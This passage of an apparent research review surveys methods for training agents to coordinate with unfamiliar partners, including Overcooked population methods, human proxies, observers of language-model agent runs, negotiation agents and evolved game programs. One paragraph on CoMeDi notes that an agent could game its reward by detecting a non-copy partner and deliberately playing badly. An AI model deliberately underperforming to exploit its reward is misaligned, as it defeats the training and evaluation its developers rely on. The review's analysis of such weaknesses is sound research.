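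Removing the checkpoints also cuts the number of partners by two-thirds, but that doesn't explain the drop. In a separate experiment, Strouse and colleagues kept all three checkpoints and varied the number of self-play runs. Training with the 12 partners from four runs led to 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 fully trained experts. Deliveries rose to 10.2 with 16 runs and 10.6 with 32, then stayed about level, at 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128.

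Two of the three test populations favour Fictitious Co-Play because they resemble its training partners. The untrained networks are new copies of a kind of partner it trained with, and the 60 self-play agents came from the same three stages of training as its partners. A study with 114 people was a harder test. Each person played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with Fictitious Co-Play delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, and people preferred it as a partner, though its lead over the agent trained on human data was only just significant (p = 0.047).

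The recordings suggest why people got on well with the Fictitious Co-Play agent. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about as evenly as people did, while the other agents mostly used one. It also moved more than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck behind its partner less often. People often stand still in this game, and so do weak partners. The agent may therefore have learned to work with a partner who stands still without learning much about individual partners. This would fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that practice in more states helps by itself.

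### Rewarding partners for being different

Training agents from different random seeds doesn't guarantee that they learn different conventions. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained five sets of four self-play agents on a task where two agents score by meeting at any of four landmarks. On average a set covered 2.8 landmarks, and in one set all four agents preferred the same one. The average is close to the 2.7 expected if four agents chose independently and at random, though the researchers describe the result as a collapse. Covering all four landmarks would take more than eight such agents on average, so populations that rely on seeds for diversity have to be large even when there are few conventions.

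One alternative is to reward the partners for differing. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, do this with a method called MEP. If π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the population's members give to action a in state s, each member receives

reward = (game reward) − α ln π̄(a | s)

An action that few members choose earns a larger bonus, and α sets the bonus's weight. The bonus pushes up the entropy of the average policy, which is the sum of two parts:

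entropy of π̄ = (average entropy of the members) + (Jensen–Shannon divergence between them)

The divergence is zero if all members have the same policy and grows as their policies become more different. But members can also raise the total, the entropy of the average policy, by acting more randomly. That entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if one agent always goes left and another always goes right, but also if both choose between left and right by tossing a coin.

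This seems to be a real risk at high values of α. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the population's entropy rose from 0.99 without the bonus to 1.79 with the largest bonus, which is about the maximum for six actions (ln 6). The average policy was therefore almost the same as choosing actions at random, and entropy alone doesn't measure how much of this randomness came from disagreement between the members.

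MEP also changes the second stage of the recipe. An ego agent that maximises its average score can neglect hard partners, because raising its score with an easy partner from 100 to 140 adds more to the average than raising its score with a hard one from 0 to 30. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank partners by the ego agent's current score with them and sample those with low scores more often. If the probabilities are proportional to rank in a population of four, the ego agent trains with its lowest-scoring partner 40% of the time and its highest-scoring partner 10%.

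CoMeDi (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) trains agents one after another and measures how different they are by cross-play, the score they get when paired with each other. It rewards each new agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier agent it is most compatible with. An agent could exploit this rule by detecting when its partner is not a copy of itself and then playing badly on purpose. To discourage this, CoMeDi also runs some episodes in which the new agent plays first with an earlier agent and then with a copy of itself, and rewards the points scored after the switch.

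Other researchers give each partner random bonuses and penalties for particular events. ZSC-Eval's test partners and CooT's training partners came from this method.

### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues' system, PopGen, produces partners without training them. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes many short descriptions of ways to play and selects the best. It then turns each description into a program that plays the game, reviews recordings of the program playing, and judges how often the program behaves as described. If the match isn't good enough, Gemini 3 Pro suggests changes and Gemini 3 Flash tries again.

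The researchers trained an ego agent with four of these partners and tested it with hand-written partners in four games. It had the highest average score in all four and the highest worst-case score, which is its average with the partner it handled worst in each training run. In Overcooked, each test partner did only part of the work. The table shows the average scores.

| Overcooked test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | Self-play |
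|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads onions only | 36 | 11 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 113 | 150 | 242 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for cooked soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 34 | 41 | 63 |

PopGen's lead in the average comes from a single partner. CoMeDi scored at least twice as high as PopGen with each of the two partners that serve. PopGen's worst-case score was 31, compared with 11 for CoMeDi, but the standard deviation of PopGen's score across runs was 45.

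The other methods were also at a disadvantage. Fictitious Co-Play used four self-play runs instead of the 32 that Strouse and colleagues used. More seriously, the self-play agents had barely learned to finish a soup. Serving rounded to 0% of their cooking actions in all 20 runs. Strouse and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps, while Teiletche and colleagues trained their Overcooked ego agents for four million. The result therefore shows that an ego agent can learn with little compute from a few competent, clearly different partners. It provides little evidence about how PopGen compares with the older methods when they have larger populations and longer training.

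The researchers also varied the number of distinct PopGen partners from one to eight, using copies to keep the population at eight. They generated five new populations for each number. With one or two distinct partners, every ego agent failed completely with at least one test partner. The worst-case score rose sharply with three distinct partners, and averaged 39 at the best number. The average score rose by 34% with the addition of a fourth distinct partner, then levelled off.

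Four partners may be enough because this kitchen has few roles. If every training partner loads onions, the ego agent never has to load them itself and fails with a partner who only serves. Once the training partners cover the main jobs, a fifth or sixth is likely to repeat one of them. A plateau near 32 self-play runs is therefore compatible with a plateau at four written partners, because most self-play runs add nothing new. In games with more ways to divide the work, the plateau should come at a larger population. ZSC-Eval's tests are consistent with this, since larger populations clearly helped only in kitchens with several recipes.

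### The most varied population did worst

If coverage is what matters, a systematic search for varied partners should work best. In 2026, researchers tested this in Overcooked with quality-diversity search. They divided the possible behaviours into 1,000 cells by how many onions an agent picked up, how many dishes it picked up and how many ingredients it put in the pot. For each cell, they searched for the highest-scoring team that behaved that way.

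They compared the resulting population with four others taken from ZSC-Eval: Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, random rewards, and TrajeDi, which rewards partners for producing different sequences of play. One ego agent trained with each population, three times with different seeds. The researchers measured each population in three ways:

- **Skill variance** is the variance of the teams' average scores.
- **Event dispersion** measures how widely the teams differ in what they do. Each team becomes a list of counts, such as onions picked up, and the lists form a cloud of points. The measure is the sum of the logarithms of the cloud's variances along its five widest directions.
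- **Joint dispersion** is the same calculation with the team's score added to the list.

They also tested whether the ego agent had inferred anything about its partner. It played half an episode with one training partner and the other half with another. An ego agent that has adapted to the first partner should lose points after the change, so the researchers calculated

Δ = (score with one partner throughout) − (score with a change halfway)

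and averaged this over all pairs. The last column of the table shows the ego agent's score with ZSC-Eval's held-out partners as a share of the achievable score, averaged over six kitchens.

| Population | Skill variance | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion | Loss after a change (Δ) | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 14.3 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 17.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
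| TrajeDi | 16.2 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.8 | 10.3 | 10.7 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population had the widest range of behaviour but produced the worst ego agent. Its negative Δ means changing partners didn't hurt the ego agent, which had probably learned to play the same way with everyone. Across the five populations, the rank correlation with the score was −0.4 for both kinds of dispersion, 0.3 for skill variance and 0.7 for Δ. The researchers conclude that a population's value depends on whether it helps the ego agent model its partners.

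Five populations are too few to establish this. If the order were random, a correlation of 0.7 or more would occur about 12% of the time. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation for dispersion changes from −0.4 to 0.2. The random-reward population also had an advantage, because ZSC-Eval makes its test partners in much the same way as that population was made.

A simpler explanation is that the quality-diversity population varied little in skill. The search started from one trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network. The population had no early checkpoints, while the other four included partners from different stages of training. Strouse and colleagues had found that removing the weaker checkpoints cut deliveries with a human proxy by more than half. The quality-diversity population may likewise have failed because it lacked weaker partners, regardless of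 how its variety affected the result. Adding weaker versions of its members and repeating the test would show whether this was the cause.

Δ also has limits as a measure of inference. If every partner needs the same response, changing partners doesn't lower the score, even when the ego agent models them perfectly. A change can also lower the score when the ego agent adapts immediately, because the new partner takes over a kitchen that someone else has arranged.

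### When variety is no use

The ego agent learns nothing useful from a partner that makes it impossible to score, because every response is equally good. MEP's sampling rule makes this worse, because it ranks a partner with a score of zero as the hardest and draws it most often. Comparing each score with that of a best response, as ZSC-Eval does in its tests, would distinguish partners that are hard to play with from partners with which no agent can score.

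Partners that behave incoherently can do more harm, because the ego agent may learn to compensate for mistakes that no real partner makes. Teiletche and colleagues therefore had a language model grade PopGen's descriptions out of 15 for realism, relevance and precision. Descriptions written independently of one another scored 14.5 but were very similar. PopGen's scored 12.7 and were 63% more varied by the researchers' measure.

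Training with varied partners also doesn't help if the ego agent has to act before it can see its partner's habit. In a single round of Hu and colleagues' lever game, an ego agent trained with partners that cover all nine 1-point levers equally earns 0.11 on average if it picks one of those levers, no more than an agent trained by self-play. A broader population helps only when the players meet for several rounds and the ego agent can see which lever its partner prefers.

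A training population can also look varied without requiring varied responses from the ego agent. Suppose two cooks carry onions to the same pot by different routes, and a third only serves soup. The first two may choose different moves in almost every state, but the ego agent should serve soup with either of them and carry onions with the third. A measure based on moves can rate the two carriers as more different from each other than either is from the server. The table lists the measures researchers have used and what each can miss.

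| Measure of variety | What raises it | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average policy | Disagreement or randomness | Whether the members differ at all |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Different moves in the same state | Whether different moves need different responses |
| Skill variance | A wide range of scores | Different habits at the same level of skill |
| Event dispersion | Different amounts of each kind of work | Where and when the work happens |
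| Distance between written descriptions | Descriptions with different meanings | Whether the agent behaves as described |
| Low cross-play scores | Partners that play badly together | Whether the cause is a convention or an unfamiliar state |

An average over a population can also hide near-copies. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence for populations of eight agents. MEP's population for Forced Coordination had an overall divergence of 0.20, but the divergence between its two most similar members was only 0.005.

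### One generalist or several specialists

Even partners that are useful and really different can be hard to learn from together. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) show this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0 points. He then learns the true number. Each Alice in the population may use her own code.

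If Bob passes until he has seen what a letter means and guesses correctly from then on, he earns about 12 points on average. But while he is still learning to play, most of his guesses are wrong, and a guess at an unknown code loses half a point on average because it is right only a quarter of the time. Passing in every round immediately improves his score, but once he always passes, he no longer finds out that guessing can earn points. In the experiment, a single Bob did about as well as the researchers' method when he trained with a small population, but with larger populations he settled into a fixed way of playing and fell behind.

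Their method trains several specialists and chooses among them during play. It first groups the training partners by how well they play together. The similarity of pairs A and B is

s(A, B) = (score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two players that trained together as pair A. In the lever game, s is 1 if both pairs use the same 1-point lever and 0 otherwise. The two onion carriers would be likely to end up in the same group, even if they took different routes. Each group then gets its own ego agent, trained only with partners from that group.

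To choose a specialist, the system predicts what the partner will do next, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. One network trained on all the partners makes this prediction, and so does a separate network for each group. The system picks the specialist for the group whose network has made predictions closest to the general network's. At the start of an episode it has no evidence, so it picks one at random.

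Ni and colleagues trained the system with ten Overcooked partners and tested it with ten others. Choosing among specialists matched or beat a single generalist in six of seven kitchens when agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was restricted. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, both approaches improved as the population grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the specialists improved more. Unlike in the signalling game, the generalist still benefited from more partners.

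Scores fell when the researchers chose specialists at random or left out the grouping, so the advantage does not come just from having more networks. The number of groups mattered less, and average scores stayed between about 0.7 and 0.8 of the maximum with two to five groups.

The test partners came from the same random-reward method as the training partners, so most of them probably resembled one of the groups. A partner that resembles none of them is still assigned one of the existing specialists. The selection rule could also hide a poor match, because it compares the networks' predictions with one another and not with what the partner does. If the general network mispredicts a partner, the specialist with the closest predictions may be making the same mistake.

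### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) trains a single agent by self-play in a large number of computer-generated kitchens. Although the agent trains only with itself, it cooperates with new partners and with people in kitchens it hasn't seen. This is likely because an agent can't rely on a memorised routine when the layout keeps changing. The varied kitchens also give it practice in many more states.

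Training in varied kitchens doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods in a simple foraging game with two goals, where two agents score by standing on the same one. Agents trained in one layout, either by self-play or with Fictitious Co-Play, failed when the goals moved. The agent trained by self-play in many layouts coped with new positions, but its score fell with a new partner, since varying the positions doesn't give unfamiliar agents a shared way to choose a goal.

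Zhang and colleagues therefore combined varied partners with varied layouts in Cross Environment Co-Play. They trained six partners by self-play in many generated kitchens, saved each at three stages of training, and then trained an ego agent with these partners in varied kitchens. In the foraging game with new partners and new goal positions, this agent scored about twice as much as the agent trained on varied layouts alone.

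The Overcooked experiments used the game's five standard kitchens and 100 newly generated ones. The single-kitchen methods trained directly in each standard kitchen. Cross Environment Co-Play had seen none of these kitchens but still had the best average cross-play score in them. The single-kitchen methods failed in the new kitchens. In a study with 73 people in two of the standard kitchens, Cross Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than all five methods it was compared with, including self-play in varied kitchens. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

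Its partners were no more varied than those of three other methods. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the standard kitchens was 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. A wider range of moves within each kitchen therefore cannot explain the better results.

Training with both varied partners and varied kitchens may not be enough on its own. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues had also tried combining the two but got poor results with standard networks. Cross Environment Co-Play gives the ego agent the extra task of predicting the next state of the game from what it has seen and its own next action. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so the task rewards the network for modelling its partner. Removing the task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

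The network did learn something about its partners, because a linear probe on its internal state could identify whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The probe became more accurate as an episode went on. The same kind of probe failed on the agent trained by self-play in varied kitchens. The ego agent also behaved differently with skilled and weak partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it was holding an onion that could go in either of two pots. It usually chose the nearer pot when its partner was skilled, but turned to the other pot, where the onion would complete a soup, when its partner was weak.

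## Do the findings hold for people and for language-model agents?

Agents that cope with varied artificial partners usually also do better with people, but tests with artificial partners can rank agents that perform similarly in the wrong order. Agents built on language models show some transfer to unfamiliar models and opponents, though most of that evidence comes from easier tasks than predicting what an unfamiliar agent will do next.

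### People and networks that imitate them

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and divided the recordings in two. They used one part to train a network to imitate human players, and an ego agent then practised with this imitator. They used the other part to train a second imitator, the human proxy, which they kept for testing so that no ego agent would be tested with a network it had practised with.

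Agents trained only with copies of themselves scored well in self-play but much worse with the proxy. The agent trained with an imitator of human players did better on average, both with the proxy and with real people. Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data, later did at least as well with people, so this result doesn't prove that human data is necessary.

A proxy can lack the individual habits that an agent could adapt to in a person. Suppose half of all people always keep left in a narrow passage and the other half always keep right. A network that imitates the pooled recordings, and takes only the current state as input, chooses each side half the time. After one meeting, an ego agent that learns from its partner's behaviour can predict which side a real person will take next, but not which side the proxy will take. In a test with this proxy, it therefore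 scores no better than an agent that ignores its partner.

A proxy's weights also stay fixed, while people learn during a session, and that learning may account for some of the improvement in Biswas and colleagues' human study. Imitation is least reliable in situations that the recorded players never got into, such as facing an agent that has stopped moving. Carroll and colleagues' imitators sometimes got stuck, so the researchers added a rule that made them move.

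In ZSC-Eval's comparison of five algorithms, the ranking with a human proxy was close to the ranking with people in one kitchen but less so in another. In later studies that used other artificial partners, the rankings also matched those with people only in some cases. Zhang and colleagues' Cross Environment Co-Play did best both with artificial partners and with people. But in Coordination Ring, the HSP agent scored slightly higher than CooT with artificial partners and far lower with people.

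Proxies can therefore identify an agent that fails with almost every partner, as plain self-play did in every ZSC-Eval ranking, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two good agents.

### Judging the runs of an unfamiliar language model

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, sending a message or command and reading what comes back. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained an observer to tell an agent's successful runs from its failed ones. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three models released in 2025: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from three benchmarks covering customer service, calls to software functions, and medical interviews that end in a diagnosis.

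A fixed text encoder turns every action and every response into a vector, and a small transformer combines these into one vector z for the whole run. For each new task, the observer first receives four successful and four failed runs, with labels. It averages the vectors of each group to get c₁ for success and c₀ for failure, then scores any other run by its distance from the two averages:

P(success) = exp(−‖z − c₁‖) / (exp(−‖z − c₁‖) + exp(−‖z − c₀‖))

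Like ToMnet, the observer adjusts to a new case from a few examples while its weights stay fixed.

The researchers measured its accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

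The table shows averages over the three benchmarks. All the test tasks were absent from training.

| Models whose runs the observer trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.77 |
| One model, not the test model | 0.795 |
| Two models, neither of them the test model | 0.835 |
| The test model, alone or with others | about 0.86 |

Adding a second training model closed roughly 60% of the gap between unseen and seen models. An observer with random weights (first row) already reaches 0.77, because the eight labelled runs come from the test model itself. Training on one other model adds only about 0.02.

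Gill and colleagues attribute the gain from adding a second model entirely to variety among models, because all the models attempted the same tasks. But they kept a task for training only if the model had succeeded at least eight times and failed at least eight times. For function calls, this left 36 tasks for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding DeepSeek-V3.2 to GPT-5-mini therefore added at least 57 tasks, which may explain part of the gain. The choice of training model also matters. With GPT-5-mini as the test model, training on Qwen3-Next-80B alone gave 0.826, and adding DeepSeek-V3.2 raised this only to 0.837.

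An observer trained on one or two benchmarks always scored lower on an unseen benchmark than the observer with random weights. On medical interviews, it scored about 0.62, compared with 0.68 for random weights. Adding a second training benchmark helped little or not at all in most cases. Training in many kitchens did help Overcooked agents in new kitchens, but those agents trained in far more than two kitchens, and the kitchens were much more alike than a customer-service desk and a clinic are.

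Predicting whether a run succeeds is also a weaker test than predicting actions. The scores in the table are for finished runs, and an observer can recognise that a run went badly without being able to predict any single step. A second version judges unfinished runs and waits when it is unsure. At a strict confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs early and was right about 84% of those. However, it had trained on runs from all three models, so this result doesn't show how well it would judge runs from an unfamiliar model.

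The researchers also used this version to stop practice runs early while a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, was learning customer-service tasks. This was a more demanding test because the first labelled examples came from a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and Qwen3-8B's policy kept changing. With one setting, which saved 47% of the computation, the trained model solved 31.9% of the test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before any training. The shortfall from ordinary training is no larger than the variation between runs, so the observer's judgements were at least good enough to learn from.

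Some wrong predictions are unavoidable. Gill and colleagues replayed the last step of each medical interview ten times. Depending on which of the three models conducted them, 17% to 34% of the interviews led to a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, so no observer could have predicted those outcomes reliably from the interview. For a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the figure was 3%.

### New opponents for a trained negotiator

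Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained language models to act for a user without giving away private facts, such as the most the user would pay in rent. An opponent model reads the agent's reply and lists the private facts it can infer. A judge model then gives each protected fact i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for how much of it the opponent could recover. The leakage is

L = (w₁s₁ + … + w_m s_m) / (w₁ + … + w_m)

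where a larger weight wᵢ marks a more damaging fact. The agent's reward is its usefulness to the user minus half the leakage.

The main agents trained against a single opponent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The researchers then tested two of these agents with Claude Haiku 4.5, which neither had met in training.

| Agent | Opponent | Leakage before training | Leakage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Training opponent | 57.7% | 14.3% |
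| Qwen3-4B | Held-out opponent | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Training opponent | 37.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out opponent | 33.5% | 6.0% |

Training reduced Qwen3-4B's leakage by 43.4 percentage points with the training opponent and by 37.6 with the held-out one, so 86.5% of the gain carried over. For Llama-3.1-8B, 82.5% carried over. These percentages slightly understate the transfer, because about 60% of the lost gain comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 recovering less to begin with.

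The test does not show that the agents can handle a new opponent's tactics. Each test item fixes the conversation, including the opponent's opening message, up to the agent's only reply. The held-out opponent then answers that reply, but the agent never sees the answer and so has nothing to adapt to. The agents had learned to write replies that the held-out opponent also found hard to exploit, which is useful but narrower than the "general information-boundary principles" that Huang and colleagues infer.

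The choice of training opponent made a large difference. Another Qwen3-4B, trained against Claude Haiku 4.5, still leaked 37.3% to the Qwen opponent, while the models trained against the Qwen opponent leaked 19.0% on average. The researchers think the Qwen opponent gave a more informative training signal. Without a score for the Haiku-trained model against Haiku itself, we can't tell whether it learned less in training or whether what it learned transferred poorly to the Qwen opponent.

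On an independent benchmark of 108 cases, the main Qwen3-4B agent harmed its user's interests in 12.0% of cases, down from 41.7%. Its leak rate barely changed, falling from 12.0% to 10.2%, a difference of about two cases.

### Programs written by language models

In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that controls three boats in a game of capture the flag, rather than playing the game itself. A search procedure keeps the versions that win most. The system, FAMOU, adds its own best programs to the pool of opponents as it goes. It also gives more weight to the opponent that the current best program does worst against, and checks promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of three.

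The final programs played five opponents used during the search and five held-out ones. The table compares FAMOU with ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system whose pool of opponents stays fixed.

| System and language model | Win rate, seen opponents | Win rate, held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 34% |
| FAMOU, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78% | 53% |
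| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52% | 34% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two systems did about equally well against seen opponents but very differently against held-out ones, so testing only against seen opponents would again have hidden the difference. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, FAMOU had a larger generalisation gap than the other system (25 points versus 19), even though it won far more games against held-out opponents.

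Li and colleagues suggest that the growing pool of opponents reduces overfitting, which would fit the results on broader training populations, but they did not test this directly. When they removed the growing pool, the combined score over all ten opponents fell from 0.521 to 0.450. However, this was a single run, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084), and they did not report results for the five held-out opponents separately. FAMOU also used more computation than its rivals. All five held-out opponents and four of the five seen ones were hand-written programs, so the study provides no evidence about language-model opponents.

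The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested language-model agents with one another in a simulation where they talk and act in ordinary language, for example to haggle over a price or agree on a pub. Their interests partly conflict. Entrants designed agents, and the organisers placed these among unfamiliar co-players, much as Melting Pot does with agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, so these results are a baseline for comparison, not a measure of what agents can do now.

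### Learning about a negotiator from past deals

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that bargain with the same opponent many times. In one game, a seller has a private production cost of 43 and a buyer has a private budget of 63. If they agree on a price, the seller earns the price minus 43 and the buyer earns 63 minus the price. Otherwise both earn nothing.

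No single strategy here is best against every opponent. For any strategy, Liu and colleagues construct an opponent that accepts a deal only if it comes with the exact message the strategy is least likely to send. Like Nachbar's contrary opponent, this opponent is unlikely to occur in practice, but it shows that a good negotiator sometimes has to adapt.

Giving a language model the history was usually not enough for it to earn more over time. Two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a model from 2025, bargained for 20 episodes under each of 49 combinations of instructions, such as "cunning" with "fairness valuing". In most combinations, the first agent earned about as much in the last five episodes as in the first five.

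Their method adds an explicit opponent model. Before each move, the agent thinks of five strategies and drafts a message for each. A second language model reads the past episodes, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation after each draft and sends the draft that led to the highest reward. Neither model's weights change.

The benefit depends on how accurate the imitation is. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove that the simulated value of any plan is wrong by at most the sum of εₕ over the opponent's remaining turns, where εₕ is the largest possible difference, at turn h, between the real opponent's probability of giving any set of replies and the model's. They also state that the plan that looks best in simulation falls short of the best plan by at most the same sum. The correct limit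 is twice that, because the simulated value can be too high for one plan and too low for the other. For example, suppose an opponent would accept offer A with probability 0.5 and offer B with probability 0.7, but the model estimates 0.61 and 0.59. Each estimate is off by 0.11, yet choosing A instead of B lowers the probability of acceptance by 0.2.

Over successive episodes, the opponent model got better at identifying the draft that would have earned the most against the real opponent. With a Gemini agent and opponents built on Claude, Qwen or Llama models, the method raised average rewards for both buyers and sellers. It had the highest average of the five methods in all six combinations, though its lead was sometimes much smaller than the variation between runs.

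These opponents also kept a history and could change their behaviour. Like fictitious play, the method models an opponent's average behaviour over past episodes, so it could lag behind an opponent whose policy moves steadily in one direction.

### Does human text already supply a broad population?

The opponent model in the negotiation study drew its information about negotiators from the language model's earlier training, not from training on a population of negotiators. That earlier training begins with pretraining on vast amounts of text, much of it written by people. The text describes hagglers, bluffers, beginners and experts, so one could argue that it covers a broader population than any researcher could build.

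The theory of prediction gives this argument some support. If a Bayesian predictor gives the right hypothesis a weight of w, its total extra loss is at most ln(1/w), which is only 13.8 nats even when w is one in a million. A model can therefore start with very broad beliefs without much extra loss, provided that those beliefs include the agent it meets and that it updates them well.

Lanctot and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors results fit this too. Without special training on the bots, their Chinchilla language models won more points per match than the reinforcement-learning agent did against bots that agent had not met. But the source code of well-known bots from those competitions had been public for years before Chinchilla was trained, so the models' training data may have included the programs they were playing against.

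A language model that has learned many kinds of behaviour may still fail to use what it has learned. Llama 2 70B failed to act on its accurate predictions in rock-paper-scissors, and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly failed to earn more from a long history until the researchers added a simulation step. Text written by people also may not cover the behaviour of language-model agents, which depends on later training and on the instructions and tools developers give them.

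The larger difficulty is that testers can't establish which agents are unfamiliar to a language model. They have a complete list of the training population for ToMnet or an Overcooked agent, but few developers publish all of a language model's training data. The two agents in the held-out test of *Loyal Agents* had not trained against Claude Haiku 4.5, but their earlier training data may have included text from related models. Developers draw on overlapping parts of the web and sometimes train one model on another's output. A model with a new name may therefore be a new individual of a known kind, and a good score with it could reflect either generalisation or recall.

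Testers could avoid part of this problem by generating opponents at random after a model's training has ended. For instance, a negotiator might accept only prices whose digits add up to a randomly drawn number. The training data may include rules of that type, but it can't show which number was drawn for this opponent. Testers could also use models whose training data is public, such as Marin-8B. Huang and colleagues trained Marin-8B along with the other two models but didn't test it with the held-out opponent. Searching its training data could show whether an opponent's own words are there, but not whether the data describes the same behaviour in other words.
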